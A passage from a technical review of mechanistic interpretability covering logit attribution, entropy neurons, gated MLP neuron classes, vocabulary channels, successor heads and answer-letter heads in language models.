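For one component on one prompt, k is the same for every token, and the error depends on the model's own logits. Tokens near the top of the prediction can therefore change places in the component's ranking, or even switch from promoted to suppressed. Across components on the same token, L is fixed but k varies. If a head lengthens the residual vector, the attribution overstates its contribution to any token whose logit is larger than the head's attributed share.

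We can't tell from the average error how often such mistakes change a ranking. If every attributed value were 1.5 times the true one, the error would be 50% but all the rankings would be correct. However, Baroni and colleagues found that the error was not consistently proportional to the effect, so some rankings are probably wrong. The average error also applies only to attention heads, whose outputs are usually much larger than those of single neurons. The problem is likely to be smaller for most neurons, because freezing the scale made no significant difference to the 100 random neurons that Stolfo and colleagues tested.

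Many researchers still accept the approximation. For example, *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) holds the scale fixed when attributing logits to whole attention and MLP blocks.

This error does not affect groups based on static token effects, since W_U w_out does not involve σ, but these groups have a different problem with entropy neurons. The unembedding nearly cancels an entropy neuron's output, and cosine similarity ignores length, so it magnifies the tiny effects that remain. Two neurons that both double the scale may have unrelated remaining effects and end up in different groups. A distance measure that accounts for length would group them together, but also with neurons that do nothing. Identifying entropy neurons as a group requires the length of the output vector and its projection onto the directions the unembedding ignores.

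### Recent tests of the entropy-neuron account

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly accepted the mechanism and examined how much it explains. A model's confidence often changes after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) selected ten entropy neurons from the last layer of each model and found that the neurons selected before and after post-training largely overlapped. The shared neurons also had very similar weight statistics. It concludes that entropy neurons cannot explain the change in confidence. That conclusion seems too strong, because post-training could change how active the neurons are without altering their output weights. The LayerNorm experiment already showed that neurons can have a completely different effect while their weight statistics stay the same.

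*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) treats entropy and token-frequency neurons as calibrating a model's output probabilities. It treats how the model arrives at the confidence it states in words as a separate matter.

According to *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), entropy neurons also influence whether a model answers from the prompt or from facts it learned in training. Replacing their activations with averages changed the source of the answer more often than doing the same to 100 sets of random neurons. Rescaling alone in the last layer cannot change which token ranks first, so if the model always outputs its top token, the neurons must also affect the order of the tokens.

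Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, shows how this could happen. LogitVar, like an unweighted cosine, can miss a difference between a few plausible candidates. Suppose the candidates after "She poured the milk into the" are "cup" and "glass", and a neuron adds 0.5 to the logit of "cup", subtracts 0.5 from that of "glass" and leaves the rest of GPT-2's vocabulary unchanged. The variance of its effects is only about 0.00001, but the neuron changes an even split between the two words to 73% and 27%.

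Xu tested ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. In each, he took the part of the final vector that lay along the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values and replaced it with its average, holding the normalisation scale fixed. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but changed the prediction several times as much on average. However, the total change in the prediction exceeded that of the random changes in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model. The results were similar when the model recomputed the scale.

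These findings do not overturn the account for GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2. In those models, Stolfo and colleagues measured changes in loss, which would have included any shift between the leading candidates, and most of the effect still passed through the scale. Xu's result may be more relevant to the Pythia and Gemma models, where most of the effect did not pass through the scale. The entropy neurons in these models may adjust small differences between plausible tokens as well as overall confidence. Measuring how each neuron changes the gap between the two leading tokens when the scale is frozen would test this.

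## Gated neurons that share an output label but differ in what they do

GPT-2's neurons read the residual stream through one input vector, and their activations are never more than slightly negative. Llama, Gemma, OLMo and many other recent models use gated neurons, which read it through two. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested this design in transformers and found that some versions worked better than the usual ReLU or GeLU. A gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the same neuron can promote the tokens on its static list in one context and suppress them in another.

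### Two input vectors and a sign

A gated neuron has a gate vector w_gate, an input vector w_in and an output vector w_out. If x is the normalised residual vector, the neuron adds

Swish(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x) · w_out

to the residual stream. The function Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^−z) is close to z for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones, with a dip to about −0.28 in between. (Gemma uses GeLU, which has a similar shape.) The activation is the product of the first two factors, and its sign depends on both.

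Suppose the top token in the neuron's static list is "review". The same neuron can then do four things:

| w_gate · x | w_in · x | Activation | Effect on "review" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | Strong promotion |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | Strong suppression |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 | Weak suppression |
| −1 | −3 | 0.81 | Weak promotion |

The sign of the static list is also arbitrary. Reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out swaps the top and bottom of the list, but it leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged on every input because the two minus signs cancel. So we can't tell from w_out alone whether a gated neuron is a prediction neuron or a suppression neuron.

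*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* works around this problem by multiplying the skew of the token effects by the cosine between w_gate and w_in. If the two reading vectors are similar, w_gate · x and w_in · x should usually have the same sign, which would make the activation positive. The paper describes this guess as not very trustworthy, and one of its case studies, discussed below, shows why.

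### Six classes of gated neuron

The paper mainly proposes comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes. The cosine between w_in and w_out shows whether the neuron adds to or subtracts from a direction it reads. The cosine between w_gate and w_out shows whether the gate also reads that direction. Only the size of this second cosine matters, because reversing w_in and w_out together changes its sign without changing the neuron. With a cutoff of 0.5, the two measures give six classes.

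| Class | cos(w_in, w_out) | Size of cos(w_gate, w_out) | What the neuron does | Share of all neurons in OLMo-7B | Prediction and suppression neurons in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Adds more of a direction it reads | 0.07% | 21 |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Adds more of a direction if a separate gate condition holds | 34.7% | 62 |
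| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | Reduces a direction it reads | 0.24% | 187 |
| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | Reduces a direction if a separate gate condition holds | 3.5% | 88 |
| Proportional change | In between | Above 0.5 | Raises or lowers the gate's direction, depending on a different input | 6.8% | 342 |
| Orthogonal output | In between | Below 0.5 | Writes a direction unlike either one it reads | 54.6% | 1,029 |

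The one-line meanings describe ideal cases, and the counts include neurons that the paper calls atypical. In an ideal enrichment neuron, for example, all three vectors are parallel. But a neuron still counts as an enrichment neuron if w_gate and w_in are perpendicular and w_out lies halfway between them, because w_out then has a cosine of 0.71 with each.

The last column is the most relevant to token labels. Its 1,729 prediction and suppression neurons have extremely concentrated token effects, since the paper's threshold was an excess kurtosis of about 231 (a normal distribution has zero). Even these neurons occur in all six classes, so a clear output label doesn't determine how a neuron's output relates to its inputs.

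### How the classes change with depth

In all 12 models examined in the paper, the median cosine between w_in and w_out is positive in the early layers and negative at the end. The models are Gemma-2 (2B and 9B), Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2 (1B and 3B), OLMo (1B and 7B), Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5 (0.5B and 7B), and Yi-6B.

In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of the neurons write to a direction similar to one they read. The share reaches half in layers 7 to 11, and more than 80% of these neurons belong to the conditional enrichment class. The few in the late layers are mostly proportional change or depletion neurons. Some models depart from this pattern. In Yi-6B, 68% of the neurons in the first layer are conditional enrichment neurons, but the class almost disappears after that until the middle of the network. In layer 9 of OLMo-1B, 17% of the neurons are conditional depletion neurons.

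The shares depend on the cutoff of 0.5, because the cosines have no natural gap there. The paper's scatter plots of the neurons show no cluster around zero, where truly orthogonal outputs would lie. Many neurons in the orthogonal output class belong to clusters centred on a positive or negative cosine but fall short of 0.5 in magnitude. The median's change of sign with depth is a firmer result because it doesn't depend on a cutoff.

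The paper suggests that enrichment in the early and middle layers adds related concepts, such as "Dublin" when the stream contains "Ireland", and that depletion in the late layers removes information that is no longer needed. This fits the feature-engineering and sharpening stages that Lad and colleagues proposed. But the paper derives the classes from weights alone and leaves to future work the ablation experiments that could test this interpretation.

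### Neurons that suppress the token that activates them

Older models have a different distribution. Gurnee and colleagues found that in GPT-2, neurons whose output opposes their input lie mostly in the earlier layers. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) reports a similar finding for OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so its neurons can write their output vector in only one direction.

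Voita and colleagues searched the first half of the network for neurons that detect particular tokens. They kept a neuron if at most five tokens accounted for 95% of its activations. Those tokens also had to activate the neuron at least 95% of the times they appeared, whatever the preceding text. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, and most detected spelling variants of a single word.

One neuron in layer 5 of the largest model activates on "weather". The tokens it promotes most include "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow that word, while the tokens it suppresses most include "weather" itself. More than 80% of the detectors suppressed the tokens that activated them. Earlier work had mostly looked at promoted tokens, and to Voita and colleagues' knowledge, this suppression was the first example of a mechanism specialised in removing information from the residual stream.

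Voita and colleagues interpret "suppresses weather" as removing the identity of the current token, which the model no longer needs after using it to find likely continuations, rather than as a statement about the next word. This interpretation assumes that the model stores the current token in a direction similar to the token's row in the unembedding matrix. They support the interpretation with projections of the output vectors but did not ablate the neurons.

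It is unclear whether these detectors would count as depletion neurons, because Voita and colleagues identified them by their activations, not by comparing weight vectors. The difference in depth between OPT or GPT-2 and the gated models may therefore be partly due to how the neurons were identified.

### Two neurons that both promote a word

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* includes a case study of one neuron from each class in OLMo-7B. For most classes, this is the prediction or suppression neuron with the highest kurtosis, so the examples are unusually easy to interpret. All of them are from the last layers. Two show especially clearly what an output label can miss.

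Neuron 4737 in layer 28 has "review" and "Review" at the top of its static list, and neuron 10900 in layer 29 has "these" and "These" at the top of its own. Judging by the lists, each appears to be a prediction neuron for a single word.

The sign of the activations doesn't separate them either, because both neurons promote their word when they activate most strongly. On 20 million tokens of OLMo's training data, activations ranged from −2.25 to 13.75 for the "review" neuron and from −2.18 to 12.79 for the "these" neuron.

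The neurons differ in their reading vectors. For the "review" neuron, w_gate and w_in both resemble w_out, with cosines of 0.50 and 0.71. It activates when the residual stream already favours "review", and it strengthens that prediction. Its highest activation was on a line break between an e-book's description and a paragraph beginning with "Reviews".

For the "these" neuron, both reading vectors point away from w_out, with cosines of −0.50 and −0.58. The gate's top tokens are "today" and "nowadays", and "these" is at the bottom. The neuron is therefore active when the stream contains words about the present time but does not yet promote "these". In the strongest example, the text describes social media tools that "come and go at the drop of a hat". "These days" would fit well next, although the sentence ended there.

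A simplified calculation shows how differently the two neurons respond. Let t measure how strongly the stream already favours the neuron's own word. Suppose both reading vectors of the "review" neuron give t. For the "these" neuron, suppose words like "nowadays" contribute 3 and the presence of "these" subtracts t, so both of its reading vectors give 3 − t.

| t | Activation of the "review" neuron | Activation of the "these" neuron |
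|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.57 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 3.52 |
| 2 | 3.52 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 8.57 | 0 |

When an earlier component promotes the neuron's word, the "review" neuron amplifies the change, while the "these" neuron reduces its own contribution. Ablating an earlier component that promotes "review" should weaken the "review" neuron too, which would further increase the loss. Ablating one that promotes "these" should make the "these" neuron more active and partly offset the increase in loss. These predictions follow from the weights, and the paper did not test them. Someone who knew only the output labels would have no reason to expect a difference.

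The cosines are more informative here than the class names. The "these" neuron is classed as a conditional depletion neuron, but the cosine between its gate and output vectors is −0.4992, just short of the −0.5 cutoff for depletion. "Depletion" is also an odd name for a neuron that mainly promotes a word. The name refers to the direction the neuron reads, here the absence of "these".

Both reading vectors detect this absence, although the angle between them is about 60 degrees. The paper calls this double checking. Two different readings of the same concept make the neuron more selective. For example, in two dimensions, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron with these two reading vectors has a strong positive activation only if both coordinates are positive, whereas a neuron that used (1, 0) twice would ignore the second coordinate.

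### A neuron that mostly does the opposite of its label

The depletion example, neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B, writes along the direction of "again". In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) revisited this neuron, which they had described in an earlier paper, using a tool that collects text examples for each of the four sign combinations. Its output vector points away from "again" in the earlier paper and towards it in *GLUScope*. The descriptions are consistent because the signs of both w_in and w_out are reversed between the two papers.

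In the GLUScope version, w_gate and w_in are similar and both point away from "again". Gerstner and Schütze therefore expected the activation to usually be positive, which would promote "again". But 67.7% of the activations had a positive gate value and a negative input value, so the neuron was suppressing "again". In the strongest examples of this kind, the next token was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". Their earlier paper suggests that the neuron prevents "again" from being predicted along with these similar words.

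Contexts where "again" would fit, such as after "once", appeared only when both values were negative, which happened 17.34% of the time. The activation is then positive and promotes "again", but the gate factor can't exceed about 0.28 in size, so these activations tend to be small and would probably be missing from a list of the neuron's highest activations. The rule based on skew and the cosine of the reading vectors would label this a prediction neuron for "again", although it suppresses the word at least about two thirds of the time.

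The promotion of "again" depends on the negative part of Swish, which researchers have often treated as negligible. Neither paper ablates this neuron, so its importance to the model is unknown. The evidence that negative gate values matter in general is stronger. In *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. They selected neurons whose gate values were far from normally distributed and set only the negative gate values to zero.

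Doing this to 2% of the neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity of Llama and Mistral. Doing it to 1% greatly reduced accuracy on two grammar tests. Kong and colleagues had to alter roughly 20% to 50% of each layer to raise perplexity by the same amount using the neurons with the most nearly normal distributions, and grammar accuracy then fell much less. In Llama, the damage was greatest in early layers. Ignoring negative gate values is therefore risky, but these results don't show how often those values matter for late neurons with clear token labels.

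### Token lists that mix unrelated topics

Each neuron in these case studies has one theme, but many other neurons have a static token list that mixes several. In Gemma-2-2B-it, for example, the output vector of neuron 6528 in layer 18 contains separate sets of tokens for riding, parents and mechanical things. When its activation is positive, the neuron promotes the words for parents and suppresses the other two sets. Someone reading its top tokens would see either only one of these topics or a confusing mix.

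ROTATE, the search for high-kurtosis directions by Avrahamy and colleagues, can separate such mixtures. It obtains each new direction v by reflecting a neuron's weight vector w:

v = (I − 2hh^T / ‖h‖²) w

The reflection changes the direction of w and preserves its length. Training adjusts h to minimise

−λ · log(1 + kurtosis(W_U v)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term rewards high kurtosis. The rest penalises directions that are only weakly related to the original neuron, and λ sets the balance between the two. The search runs for 50 rounds. Avrahamy and colleagues call each direction it finds a "vocabulary channel". Without masking the tokens of earlier channels, the search kept finding nearly the same direction. With masking, runs from different random starting points found similar sets of channels, and matched channels had an average cosine similarity of 0.9.

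Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B-it and of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the input side, they split each neuron's gate vector into channels and had a language model describe each channel from its top tokens and some text examples. They then generated 40 sentences that matched each description and 40 that didn't. For 46% to 71% of the descriptions, depending on the layer, the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more strongly than the others. The best comparison method, which used SAE features similar to the neuron's weights, reached 34% to 49%.

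In another test, a language model was given a text that activated the neuron and had to pick the matching channel description from five options. It was right 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, but the channels still failed to explain many of the neuron's activations.

A third test removed one channel from the gate vector. The neuron's activation fell towards zero on texts assigned to that channel, but hardly changed when other channels were removed. This contrast is partly built into the test, because each text was assigned to the channel with which its residual vector had the largest dot product, and the drop after removal is proportional to that dot product. The small effect of removing other channels is more informative, because it suggests that different texts activate the neuron through different channels.

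Cutting a raw token list into pieces doesn't work nearly as well. In a sample of 20 neurons, repeatedly taking the top 50 tokens and masking them gave descriptions that passed the sentence test only 10% of the time.

### Comparison with descriptions based on activations

Avrahamy and colleagues also combined the channel descriptions into two descriptions of each neuron, one for positive activations and one for negative. For 150 neurons in three layers of the Llama model, they compared these with descriptions based on the texts that activate each neuron most. A language model judged which description better explained a given activation. In a separate check, this judge agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another.

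For moderately strong activations, ranked 100 to 500, the ROTATE descriptions won 63% to 69% of the comparisons with an established activation-based method. For the 100 strongest, they nearly tied with a method that combined text examples and raw token lists. A description written from extreme examples may leave out inputs that activate the neuron less strongly, which could explain ROTATE's advantage at moderate activations.

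The judge was told that a description should win if at least one of its themes fitted the example, and that its other themes should not count against it. This probably helped ROTATE, whose descriptions tend to list many themes, because a long list will fit some text by luck. ROTATE still lost on one neuron that was active on "poem" in a sentence about prose poetry. Its description listed code, compound words, Slavic fragments and several other things, while the activation-based description mentioned poetic forms.

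These comparisons also test only descriptions of when a neuron is active. Those descriptions come from w_gate and w_in, so their success doesn't show that channels of w_out correctly describe what the neuron promotes. The evidence for output channels comes from the decoding test described earlier, where removing a channel made its words disappear from the model's description of the vector.

For 20 gate vectors, Avrahamy and colleagues looked up each channel's top 50 tokens in the ranking given by the undivided vector. The tokens' median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Randomly chosen tokens would have a median rank of about 128,000, so the undivided vector hardly favours most of these tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues present the result as evidence that the channels uncover tokens that the plain readout misses, but its closeness to chance suggests particular caution about output channels.

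For a gate vector this may be harmless, because different texts can match different channels. But the neuron always adds its whole output vector, so if one channel promotes a token and the others cancel the effect, the neuron does not directly promote that token. The ranking check did not include output vectors, so we don't know how common this cancellation is.

### One group or several

Clustering gated neurons by the cosine of their static token effects can fail even when every token list has a single theme. If two neurons have the same gate vector, and the w_in and w_out of one are the negatives of the other's, they do the same thing, but their token effects have a cosine of −1. Comparing the neurons' actual contributions on a sample of texts avoids this problem, because each contribution includes the activation's sign.

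Neurons with mixed token lists are also hard to group with k-means. If a neuron's token effects are the sum of n unrelated patterns of equal strength, its cosine with a neuron that has only one of those patterns is 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two patterns and 0.5 for four. K-means has to put the mixed neuron in one group, where it is only moderately similar to the other members, and the grouping doesn't show its connection to the remaining groups.

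Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it belongs to at least two groups. In the strongest examples, its activation is positive in code with comparison operators and in text about positive and negative quantities. The neuron then promotes words such as "negative" and "positive". Its activation is negative in phrases like "it wasn't until 1817", which reverses the output and promotes "wasn't", "until" and "waiting". The two uses are both loosely related to negation, but a single label would either miss one of them or be too vague to predict either.

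It therefore seems better to let groups of gated neurons overlap, and to record the sign and the input condition with each token set. For instance, the "these" neuron would belong to a group that promotes "these" when time words are present and "these" is not yet favoured. SAE features are another response to mixed neurons, but they divide up a layer's activations instead of one neuron's weights.

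A neuron that belongs to several groups still has a single activation, which multiplies the whole of w_out, so all its output channels become stronger or weaker together. Which channels matter in a given text depends on which tokens already have a substantial probability. To test whether a neuron belongs in a group, a researcher could remove only that group's channel from w_out, run the model on ordinary text where the neuron is active, and check whether the probabilities of the channel's tokens change while those of the neuron's other tokens stay the same.

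## Attention heads whose favoured token depends on the input

An attention head can promote entirely different tokens depending on which token it attends to, whereas a gated neuron keeps the same list of tokens even when it reverses which ones it promotes and which it suppresses. For example, the same head may promote "Tuesday" when it attends to "Monday" and "4" when it attends to "3". A label for such a head therefore has to be a table that gives the output tokens for each input token.

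### A separate token list for each attended token

Researchers usually write the product of a head's output and value matrices as W_OV. As *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets out, the head's output is an attention-weighted sum over positions. With A_s for the attention to position s and r_s for the normalised residual vector there, the head's token effects before the final normalisation are

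Σ_s A_s · (W_U W_OV r_s)

The part in brackets is a list of one attended position's effects on every token, and the attention weights determine how much each list contributes to the sum. A head in GPT-2 small passes everything through 64 numbers, so it can combine at most 64 independent lists.

This table shows an invented head as an example. Each row is a token the head can attend to, and each column gives the head's effect on one of four output tokens.

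| Attended token | Monday | Tuesday | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Average | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

If the head gives 90% of its attention to "Monday" and 10% to "3", its effect is 2.6 on "Tuesday" and −0.6 on "4". Reversing these percentages swaps the two effects.

The average row suggests a head that promotes "Tuesday" and "4". A head that mapped "Monday" to "4" and "3" to "Tuesday" would have the same average, although it would be useless for counting or naming days. Averaging over more inputs can hide even more. Suppose the head maps each of the seven days to the next, with an effect of 3 on the right day and −1 on the other six. Every day is the successor of exactly one other day, so each gets the same average, (3 − 6)/7, or about −0.43. A head that copied the attended day with the same effect sizes would have the same averages.

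Other fixed lists have a similar problem. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) projects each token's unembedding vector onto the small subspace that a head's weights span, and lists the tokens with the longest projections. This is a reasonable way to find which tokens a head handles, but a head that copies a day and one that outputs the next day could write to the same subspace and so have the same list.

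To compare heads by function, a researcher has to compare whole tables. The full table for one GPT-2 head has about 2.5 billion entries, but the Gram matrix shortcut for neurons extends to heads. Let A and B be the W_OV matrices of two heads, E a matrix whose columns represent the input tokens, G = W_U^T W_U and C = E E^T. The dot product of the two tables is then

trace(A^T G B C)

In GPT-2 small, all four matrices are 768 × 768. Setting G and C to the identity gives the plain similarity between W_OV matrices, which *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also measures. That paper found weak evidence that different previous-token heads read from and write to largely different subspaces, so heads with similar attention patterns may not have similar tables.

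### Successor heads

The best-known table of this kind belongs to successor heads, which map an item in an ordered series to the next one. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) found them in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models. Earlier, Gould, Ho and colleagues found in *mechanistically interpreting time in gpt 2 small* that two heads alone could account for most of the model's ability to complete "If today is Monday, tomorrow is", and that the result extended to months and numbers.

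To compute the table from the weights, Gould, Ong and colleagues pass each token's embedding through the first MLP before applying the head:

T = W_U W_OV MLP_0(W_E)

The first MLP matters because a head in a later layer never receives the raw embedding. Ameisen and Batson (2024, *Circuits Updates*) replicated the work in an 18-layer model at Anthropic and also saw the token representations change sharply between the embedding and the output of the first MLP. They used the residual stream after that MLP as the input to every head. This gave sensible tables even for late layers, although the representations came from near the start of the network.

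The test set contained numbers (as numerals, Roman numerals and words), letters, days and months, all written as single tokens. A head's successor score is the share of input tokens for which the head promotes the correct next item more than any other token in the set. The best head scored about 80% and the second-best about 60%. When the second-best head was wrong, the token it promoted most was usually still related to the input, such as a number for a number or a unit of time for a day.

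The score ranks the successor only against other tokens in the test set, so a head could score 100% and still promote an unrelated word above every successor. The score also leaves out most of what the table contains. For the input "1", the best head promoted "2" most, but also promoted "two", "second" and "February", and later numbers such as "3" and "4". It almost always suppressed earlier items in the same series. Gould and colleagues likewise describe a bias towards items later than the input. A fuller label would be "the next item, with some support for later items and for equivalents in other series".

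### Breaking the tables into shared parts

Ameisen and Batson also compared all the model's heads with one another. They flattened each head's table of ordinal tokens into a vector and applied independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent patterns whose weighted sums reproduce the data. One pattern was succession, and another mapped each item to itself or to an equivalent, such as "Monday" to "Mon". A few others mapped a whole category to itself without regard to order, so that any number promoted the small numbers about equally.

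This method seems better for heads than assigning each one to a single cluster, because one head can mix succession with a general preference for its category. But it allows negative weights, so a head that copies and one that suppresses copying belong to the same component with opposite signs, and therefore share a label.

A head can score high in the table without contributing to predictions, because it rarely attends to days or numbers or because its output is too small to matter. Ameisen and Batson therefore ran the model on sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5" and replaced each head's output with its average. The three heads with the highest successor scores ranked first, third and fifth by their effect on the logit of the correct next item. The heads ranked second and fourth were in layers 3 and 5, well before the three successor heads in layers 10, 11 and 13. These earlier heads may work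 by affecting the later heads or MLPs.

This is good evidence that the table identifies heads that matter for counting sequences. It is also preliminary, and Ameisen and Batson ask readers to treat it like an experiment presented at a lab meeting. A faster attribution method agreed with the other measures on the top head but otherwise agreed poorly with them. Ameisen and Batson also do not know whether the heads play the same role in ordinary prose.

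### What the series have in common

Gould and colleagues argue that a head that advances days, months and numbers uses a shared representation rather than a separate rule for each item. In their account, the first MLP's output for a token is approximately the sum of a part for its position in a series and a part for the series itself. "3" and "March" share the position part but differ in the series part. A head that moves the position forward by one and leaves the series unchanged will turn "3" into "4" and "March" into "April".

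The position part contains what they call mod-10 features. Each corresponds to a final digit, so the feature for 3 is present in 3, 13 and 23. To test whether the head uses these features, they edited the representation before it reached the head, subtracting the feature for the token's own value and adding the feature for another. They then checked which token the head promoted. For example, replacing the feature for 3 with the one for 6 in "March" should make the head promote "July" instead of "April".

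These edits worked for numbers and months but failed for days and letters. The mod-10 features therefore partly explain how the head maps 3 to 4 but, on this evidence, not how it maps Monday to Tuesday. They also cannot fully explain how it handles months or larger numbers. January and November, the first and eleventh months, share a mod-10 feature, so the head must use other information to distinguish them.

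Gould and colleagues traced the period of ten to neurons in the first MLP whose activations repeat every ten numbers. These neurons help prepare the head's input, and the paper does not call them "successor neurons". The well-documented successor components are attention heads. This makes sense because a neuron that promotes "Tuesday" after "Monday" would also promote it after "Wednesday" if it were active there with the same sign. A group of neurons could implement succession with one neuron per day, but each neuron's label would then be a particular day.

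### The same head in ordinary text

Gould and colleagues also examined a successor head of a Pythia model on natural text from the Pile, the public dataset on which Pythia was trained. It did four recognisable things there:

- It promoted the next item in a series.
- It copied earlier tokens.
- It promoted items later than the one it attended to, without singling out the next.
- It helped to predict acronyms from the words they stand for.

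Only the first of these behaviours matches the name "successor head". One could have predicted the greater-than behaviour from the table of ordinal tokens, where the head already promoted later items, but not the acronym behaviour, because the test set doesn't include the words that make up organisations' names. A table restricted to days, months, letters and numbers can show that a head performs succession, but not what it does with the rest of the vocabulary.

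### Heads that choose an answer letter

Multiple-choice questions come closer to ordinary classification, because the letters A to D serve as class labels. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used them to study Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 80 layers of 64 heads each. The questions came from six topics in MMLU, a large benchmark of exam-style questions. Each prompt listed four answers and ended with "Answer: (", so that the next token would be a letter on its own.

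Choosing the correct letter is a separate skill from finding the answer. Lieberum and colleagues tested models on a task that requires no factual knowledge: picking which of four options matched a given word. Only the 70-billion-parameter model did better than chance. The versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters answered with one of the four letters but did not reliably pick the right one.

To find the components that choose the letter, Lieberum and colleagues used direct logit attribution with one change. They took each component's effects on the four letters, subtracted the average of those four effects, and recorded what remained for the correct letter. They call this the net direct effect:

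net effect = effect on the correct letter − mean effect on A, B, C and D

A component that adds 3 to the logits of all four letters has a net effect of zero. It may be important for recognising that the prompt calls for a letter, but it doesn't help choose which one. Subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary instead would give such a component a high score. Lieberum and colleagues found several such components and deliberately left them out.

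32 attention heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total positive net effect, averaged over 128 prompts. When the researchers ran the model on one question but replaced the outputs of these 45 components with their outputs from another, the model mostly gave the answer to the second question. These components are therefore sufficient to largely determine the model's choice.

Lieberum and colleagues sorted the heads by where they attend from the final position, weighting attention by the length of the value vector at each position so that attention to an empty vector would not count. They describe four classes, with blurred boundaries:

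| Class | Where the head attends |
|---|---|
| Correct letter | The letter of the correct answer |
| Single letter | Mostly one particular letter, whatever the answer |
| Uniform | All four letters about equally |
| Amplification | The last few tokens of the prompt |

The amplification heads probably strengthen information already in the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues inferred this from the heads' late position and attention pattern but did not test it directly.

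The contrast between the first two classes is the most useful for labelling. Suppose one head always adds 2 to the logit of the correct letter, and another always adds 2 to the logit of "B".

| Correct answer | Net effect of the correct-letter head | Net effect of the "B" head |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| D | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0 |

On questions where the answer is B, the two heads are indistinguishable, and both would get the label "promotes B". Across all questions, the first head promotes the letter of the correct answer, while the second promotes B whatever the answer is.

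By this arithmetic, a head with fixed effects has an average net effect of zero when the four answers are equally common. The single-letter heads still made the list, so their effects must vary somewhat with the answer or benefit from an uneven mix of answers in the sample. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that several such heads could add up to a general method even though none could choose the right letter alone. Most of the 13 MLPs were also specialised, contributing strongly when one or two particular letters were correct and doing little or causing harm on the others.

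A table of inputs and outputs could miss the difference between these classes. A head that copies whichever letter it attends to has the same table whether it attends to the correct letter or always to "B". The table depends on W_OV, while the query and key matrices determine which letter the head attends to. This matters less for successor heads, where the interesting step is the change from "Monday" to "Tuesday". The output step in correct-letter heads only copies the letter, so nearly everything of interest is in the attention.

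### How far the label "correct letter" extends

Lieberum and colleagues therefore studied the attention of the correct-letter heads. They centred each head's queries and keys and found that three dimensions captured roughly 65% to 80% of the variance. Attention computed from these three dimensions worked as well as the original. In the head with the largest direct effect, the keys for the four letters formed four tight clusters arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query for each correct letter pointed towards that letter's cluster.

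They suspected that the clusters stood for "first item", "second item" and so on, and tested this by changing the prompts. Removing the introduction or replacing the line breaks between answers made little difference. When random capital letters replaced A to D, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly at the task, and the correct-letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. So the heads partly track an item's place in a list and partly depend on the specific letters.

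In the numbered version, the heads' values appeared intact, but the heads paid almost no attention to the numbers. Lieberum and colleagues call this observation anecdotal. If it holds up, a table would correctly show that the heads can copy numbers but would still give the wrong prediction about what they do.

The net direct effect also misses components that affect the output through other components. One head in layer 24 had a small direct effect but a large total effect. It attends to the text of the correct answer and moves information from there to the final position, where the correct-letter heads use it to select which letter to attend to. Conversely, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which the researchers could not fully explain. On questions where the answer was B, almost all 45 components had a negative total effect when patched one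 at a time. This is hard to reconcile with the success of patching all 45 together. One suggested explanation is that other components compensate when a single one changes.

### Scoring heads for a list of relations

Each of these studies starts from one task. MAPS, a method from Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, scores every head in a model for many input-output relations at once. It computes each head's table from the weights, again with the first MLP applied to the embeddings. (For Llama-3.1 70B, leaving out the MLP gave better results.) A relation R is a list of token pairs, such as "France" and "Paris" for countries and their capitals. The relation score is the share of pairs (s, t) for which t is among the k tokens that the head promotes most when given s:

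φ_R = (pairs with t in the top k for s) / (all pairs in R)

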